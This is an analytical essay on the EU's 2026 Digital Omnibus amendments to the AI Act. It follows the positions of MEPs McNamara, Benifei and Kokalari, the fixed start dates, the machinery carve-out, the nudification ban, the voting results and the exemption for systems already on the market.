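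The Socialists and Democrats had also warned that a delay would cause legal uncertainty, and in the short term they were right. Caroli (2025), in *First thoughts on the Digital Omnibus*, pointed out that if Parliament and the Council missed the August 2026 date, the original rules would apply for a few months and then stop. She noted that Parliament had needed almost nine months just to settle its negotiating position on the sustainability reporting omnibus. The AI proposal had to get through the whole procedure in about the same time.

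The amending law is dated 8 July 2026, 25 days before the deadline. Until shortly before then, companies could not be sure whether they had weeks or more than a year to prepare. Rejecting the delay would have settled the date but left them unsure which tests an authority would accept.

### A start date that the Commission controls

Benifei's group wrote its letter before the Commission had published its plan for a movable start date, and McNamara does not seem to have attacked the idea directly. But he wrote in eolas that fixing the new dates gave businesses "the certainty they need". The Commission had claimed the same advantage for its movable date, saying in a statement quoted by Capacity, a telecoms news site, that companies would have to apply the rules only "once the necessary support tools and standards are in place". This was not quite true, since the rules would have applied at the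 fixed limit even without standards.

McNamara's view of certainty is more convincing. Under the Commission's plan, a company with an Annex III system might have had only six months' notice. It would have had to prepare early, perhaps spending money unnecessarily, or bet that the decision would come late. The Commission alone would have judged whether the support was "adequate", so companies that wanted more time would have had a strong incentive to keep lobbying it.

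The movable date had one advantage for people who opposed a long delay. If the Commission had declared the support adequate on 2 August 2026, the Annex III rules would have applied from 2 February 2027, ten months before the limit. A fixed date in December 2027 would rule out an earlier start.

### Registration and AI literacy

Benifei and his co-signatories were "extremely worried" that fewer registration duties would weaken transparency and accountability. Birgit Sippel, who also signed the letter, later criticised letting AI companies decide for themselves whether their systems are high-risk. The original Act already allowed this, but required providers who claimed an exemption to register their systems in a public database. EDRi's *AI Omnibus* reports that sixty organisations, public authorities and individuals urged lawmakers to reject the Commission's rollback of transparency, which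 they said offered companies "negligible benefits".

The critics have the stronger argument. The Commission could reply that authorities could still ask to see a provider's reasons, but an authority would first have to know that the system exists. If the maker of a hiring tool wrongly decided that its product performs only a narrow procedural task, a public entry would let a regulator, a journalist or a rejected applicant notice the mistake, which might otherwise come to light only after a complaint. Registering the system should also add little work, because the provider has to write down its reasoning anyway.

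The case for easing the literacy duty is stronger. The duty applied to every organisation that used an AI system, however small the organisation or harmless the system, and much of the money the Commission hoped to save businesses was to come from dropping it.

Benifei himself thought public institutions were doing too little. In a podcast interview that Mukherjee summarised for The American Bazaar, he called for "more institutional commitment" to preparing the public for AI. The Commission's proposal would have partly met this call by giving public institutions the job of encouraging training. But he also signed a letter calling for providers and deployers to do more, and the proposal would have required less of them.

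## What Parliament changed and what became law

After Parliament made McNamara a rapporteur in January 2026, he could turn his objections into amendments, but only if Arba Kokalari agreed. She wanted a simpler Act, while he wanted to give companies time and keep the Act's protections.

### Parliament's position in March

Kokalari based her case on competitiveness. In the European Parliament's *MEPs support postponement of certain rules on artificial intelligence*, she called for more investment, fewer differences between member states and an end to overlaps with product safety law. She also said that companies needed to know whether their systems were high-risk and that the EU should not "punish companies who introduce innovative AI features in safe products".

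The two rapporteurs accepted that the high-risk rules had to start later, but did not want the Commission to choose when. According to PPC Land, a marketing news site, they blamed the delay on late standards, guidelines and national structures. Their report replaced the Commission's movable start with fixed dates of 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems and 2 August 2028 for Annex I systems. These were the latest dates the Commission had proposed, so Parliament gave companies the longest delay in exchange for certainty about when the rules would start.

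Fixed dates also removed an incentive that the Commission's plan had given companies to delay the standards. Laura Caroli, a former adviser to Benifei who helped negotiate the original Act, had pointed out this incentive. She wrote that if she were one of those companies, she would try to delay the standards further to be sure of getting the last possible date.

The internal market and civil liberties committees adopted the report on 18 March by 101 votes to 9, with 8 abstentions. On 26 March the full Parliament backed it by 569 to 45, with 23 abstentions. The European Parliament's *Results of roll-call votes* (2026) records McNamara in favour. It does not list Benifei for that vote or the next two, on a shipping convention and a science agreement with Lebanon, so he was probably absent rather than choosing not to vote.

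Benifei's group had "firmly" opposed any delay in November, but only two of its members now voted against a delay. Three abstained, including Birgit Sippel, who had signed the November letter with him. More than half of the votes against came from The Left.

### Should products leave the Act?

The hardest dispute was over AI in regulated products. Manufacturers complained that they would have to comply with both the AI Act and the safety laws for their products. In its March position, Parliament largely accommodated them. It said the Act's duties could be lighter for products that sectoral law already covers, such as medical devices, radio equipment and toys, and that the Commission should fill any gaps by updating those laws.

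McNamara told Soares (2026), in *EU’s AI Act Delays Let High-Risk Systems Dodge Oversight*, that overlapping rules can be hard for companies to manage. But he warned that moving the AI rules into product laws might delay the standards for those products and amount to deregulation. Drafters had been working on standards for the AI Act's requirements. If each product law got its own AI requirements instead, legislators would have to write those first, and the drafters would have to adapt their work to each law.

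Soares published his warning a week after voting for Parliament's position, which he had helped to draft. He had described that position as a compromise acceptable to "at least the centrist parties", and what he warned about was probably one of the concessions it required.

Sergey Lagodinsky, a German Green MEP, was more hostile, saying that existing product laws contain no safeguards specific to AI and that a company working in several sectors would face different requirements in each. Caroli gave the example of a doll with a built-in chatbot that tells a child to do something harmful. She said nobody could hold the manufacturer accountable until toy safety law included AI rules.

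Industry's case is good where a product law already requires the same thing as the Act, because a second assessment then adds cost but no protection. It is much weaker where the product law doesn't cover AI. Exempting the doll's maker from the Act would remove the only rule that applies to the doll's AI.

### The failed talks and the August deadline

Parliament and the Council had expected to reach a deal in late April but failed. Mondaq's *Digital Omnibus on AI* attributes the delay to disagreement over the products in Annex I. The Greens, who were in the negotiations, said in Greens/EFA's *EPP stalls AI Omnibus negotiations with far right* (2026) that Kokalari's group had stalled for hours, that Commissioner Virkkunen then proposed a two-week break, and that all this was for the technology lobby and "a handful of German companies". This is one side's account, but it agrees with Mondaq's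 on what the dispute was about.

About three months remained before the Annex III rules would apply as first written. In that time both committees, the full Parliament and the Council had to approve a deal, and the EU had to publish it in 24 languages.

The deadline put pressure on both supporters and opponents of the delay. The European People's Party wanted wider exemptions for products, but if it held out too long it would lose the delay as well. Opponents could block the delay just by waiting, but the Greens did not want the rules to start without standards or authorities, and their negotiator Kim van Sparrentak warned of a "total legal vacuum". Without a deal, they would also have lost a new ban on "nudification" tools, which make sexual images of real people without their consent.

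The Commission could have avoided much of this. In November, Caroli had argued for a "quick fix", a separate bill that changed only Article 113, which sets the Act's start dates. She thought it could pass in as little as a couple of months, giving Parliament more time for everything else. DigitalEurope, the trade association, also wanted the delay handled separately, although it had very different hopes for the Act. Companies need to know the date to decide whether to pay for compliance work, and a short bill could have settled it early in 2026.

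Passing the delay first in a separate bill would have made the other changes harder to pass. Nothing would have forced Parliament to finish them, and critics could have asked for the missing impact assessment without being blamed for chaos in August.

### The deal and the June vote

The negotiators reached a deal in the early hours of 7 May, after talks that McNamara called "fast and fierce". Machinery was the only group of products removed from the Act. It has to comply with the EU's machinery law alone, and the Commission can add health and safety requirements to that law for AI that the Act would class as high-risk (EUbusiness, *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence*, 2026).

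Other regulated products stay under the Act, but to remove duplication, the Commission may limit a duty in the Act where a product law protects people at least as well. For example, if medical device law already required equally good risk management, the Commission could remove the Act's risk management duty for those devices but keep its rules on human oversight. EUbusiness reports that the Commission would do this by implementing act, but the preamble to the amending law specifies delegated acts, which Parliament or the Council can block.

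The deal also narrowed the meaning of "safety component", the term that makes many Annex I systems high-risk. AI that only assists users or improves performance no longer counts, unless its failure would endanger someone. Software that saves electricity in a lift would probably be excluded, but software that stops the doors from closing on a passenger would count as a safety component. This gave Kokalari much of the clarity she had asked for.

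McNamara's warning largely prevailed, since only machinery moved instead of many sectors. He called it "a limited change on machinery products, with clear safeguards", but those safeguards depend on the Commission. Nobody loses protection if the Commission has written the machinery requirements by August 2028, when the Act's rules for products were due to start. If it is late, machines will have no equivalent of the Act's high-risk rules, which is the problem he had described.

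The two committees approved the deal on 2 June by 93 votes to 4, with 15 abstentions, according to Agence Europe's *Provisional agreement on ‘digital omnibus’ gets green light* (2026). The full Parliament approved it on 16 June by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions.

Most of the abstentions came from the right. HowTheyVote.eu's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* lists 62 from the European Conservatives and Reformists (ECR), 51 from Patriots for Europe and 22 from Europe of Sovereign Nations. In March these groups had supported Parliament's position almost unanimously. Pisonero Hernández reports in *European Parliament gives final green light to simplification of EU rules* that Piotr Müller of the ECR said the final text did too little to simplify the rules. The Patriots tried to have the deal rejected and lost by 468 votes to 135.

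Benifei's group, the Socialists, voted 114 to 4 for the deal, with 11 abstentions. McNamara's group, Renew, voted 57 to 0 for it, also with 11 abstentions. The Left cast 31 of the 57 votes against. France was the exception among the large countries, with 57 of its 73 voting MEPs abstaining. Szczepanski (2026) reports in *AI Omnibus* that these included most of the French members of Renew and the Socialists.

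The Council approved the regulation on 29 June (Council of the EU, *Voting result*, 2026). *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (European Parliament and Council, 2026) appeared in the Official Journal on 24 July and took effect on 27 July, six days before the deadline.

### What changed between the proposal and the law

| | Commission's proposal | Parliament's position | Final law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annex III rules start | Movable, 2 December 2027 at the latest | 2 December 2027 | 2 December 2027 |
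| Annex I rules start | Movable, 2 August 2028 at the latest | 2 August 2028 | 2 August 2028 |
| Registering systems that providers judge exempt | Duty dropped | Committees voted to keep the duty | Duty kept, with less information required |
| AI literacy | Governments encourage it | Companies must support it | Companies must support it |
| Sensitive data to correct bias | All systems, where "necessary" | All systems, where "strictly necessary" | All systems, where "strictly necessary" |
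| Marking AI-generated content (older systems) | By 2 February 2027 | By 2 November 2026 | By 2 December 2026 |
| Products under sectoral law | Stay under the Act | Lighter duties under the Act | Machinery leaves; the Commission can remove duplicate duties for others |
| Nudification tools | No ban | Ban | Ban from 2 December 2026 |

The fixed dates met McNamara's wish for certainty. They did nothing for Benifei's objection to the delay itself.

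Benifei and his co-signatories did better on registration. The committees deleted the Commission's change to Article 6(4), which contains the duty to register. The final law still requires providers to make an entry in the database, but with less information.

The final rule on AI literacy is a compromise. Providers and deployers must "take measures to support" their staff's understanding of AI, but they no longer have to ensure a sufficient level of it. An authority could still object to a company that does nothing, though it would have more trouble objecting to one that offers a poor course.

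On sensitive data, Parliament restored the stricter threshold but accepted that the permission should cover all AI systems, not only high-risk ones. This was a larger concession than it looks because, according to Caroli, the Commission had pushed until the very end of the original negotiations for the Act to count as an additional legal basis for using such data, and Parliament had refused. The amending law's preamble now calls the permission a legal basis and extends it to providers and deployers of other systems. It gives the example of scoring tools for public permits, which can shut some groups out of a service without being high-risk.

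The AI Office got the larger role the Commission wanted, except in areas such as policing, border management, the courts and financial institutions, where national authorities keep control.

### The ban on nudification tools

McNamara is proudest of the amendment banning nudification tools, which did not address any of the objections he or Benifei had made to the proposal. The Commission had not proposed a ban. Pressure for one grew after a scandal over Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, and both Parliament and the Council took up the idea.

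The ban covers realistic sexual or intimate images, video and audio of an identifiable person who has not consented, and all child sexual abuse material. Providers may not sell a system designed to make this material, or a general image generator if such material is a foreseeable and reproducible result and they have not taken reasonable steps to prevent it. Users break the ban only if they set out to make such material.

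In April, researchers at the Centre for Democracy and Technology Europe had criticised the drafts for relying on "effective" safeguards without explaining the term. They also feared that checking consent would create privacy risks. The final preamble partly addresses the first criticism. It lists measures such as filters, refusal training and usage restrictions, and treats them as adequate if they match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent the material or sufficiently reduce its likelihood. Authorities and courts will still have to interpret "sufficiently". The privacy problem remains, because a tool made for consensual images must collect proof of consent.

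McNamara had hoped the ban could apply from July, while the Council preferred a date around February 2027, according to Caroli. They settled on 2 December 2026.

### Systems already on the market

In March MEPs voted on three amendments to the paragraph of Article 111 that exempts high-risk systems already on the market when the rules start. Parliament kept the exemption, which Lagodinsky called "a loophole".

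Suppose two companies make similar programs for ranking job applicants. The first puts its program on the market in November 2027 and the second in January 2028. The second company must meet all the high-risk requirements before selling its program. The first does not have to meet any of them, and that could still be true in 2035. Under the interpretation in the Commission's proposal, it could also keep selling new copies of the same version. Under the original dates, both programs would have had to comply.

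The first company would lose its exemption if it significantly changed its program's design after 2 December 2027. Replacing the model that ranks the applicants might well count as a significant change, while a new screen layout presumably would not. Hiring software changes often, so some exemptions may not last long. But the rule gives a company a reason to put off improvements, including ones that would make its program fairer.

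The Act is stricter if the first program is intended for public authorities. It must then comply by 2 August 2030, a date the Commission's proposal didn't change. Soares gives 31 December 2030, which seems to be a mix-up with the Act's date for AI in the EU's own large databases, such as those for border control. Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions* shows that Article 111 covers these in a separate paragraph.

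Lagodinsky and Bram Vranken of Corporate Europe Observatory both feared that companies would race to sell risky systems before the deadline. Fixing the date strengthened the incentive to do so, because companies now know the last day on which they can launch an exempt product, whereas under the Commission's plan they could not be sure how long they had. Nobody has shown that such a race is under way, and large buyers may prefer a program that meets the new rules.

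### Reactions and the state of the standards

The rapporteurs described the law differently. Kokalari told Parliament in June, "We are pressing the pause button on the AI Act," and she presented the changes as a cut in red tape. McNamara said the aim had been legal certainty "while preserving the AI Act's architecture", as quoted by the European Parliament.

Despite the improvements, Amnesty International's *EU: AI Omnibus deal*, a joint appeal with EDRi, Access Now, AlgorithmWatch and other civil society groups, urged Parliament and the governments to reject the deal. The groups said that it weakened the Act and taught companies that lobbying could reopen settled protections. Diego Naranjo of the campaign group Liberties said that it "begins the dismantlement of digital protections in Europe". The Greens and The Left welcomed the nudification ban but complained in the June debate that the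 EU had "yielded to blackmail". Even so, 35 of the 46 Greens who voted supported the deal.

The standards were still unfinished when Parliament and the Council adopted the law. According to its preamble, compliance was more burdensome than expected because the standards were late and because national authorities and assessment systems were slow to be set up. Caroli considers the second problem more serious, because nobody can enforce the Act in a country that has not set up its authorities.

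The new dates do not depend on either. If a standard for hiring software appears in September 2027, the software's makers will have about three months to use it before the rules start. If it appears in 2028, they will have to start complying without it, unless Parliament and the Council pass another delay. In their March report, the rapporteurs had asked the Commission to have its support measures ready "in due time to avoid further application delays". The final law also requires the Commission to write guidance for makers of Annex I products on how to comply with as little extra work as possible.
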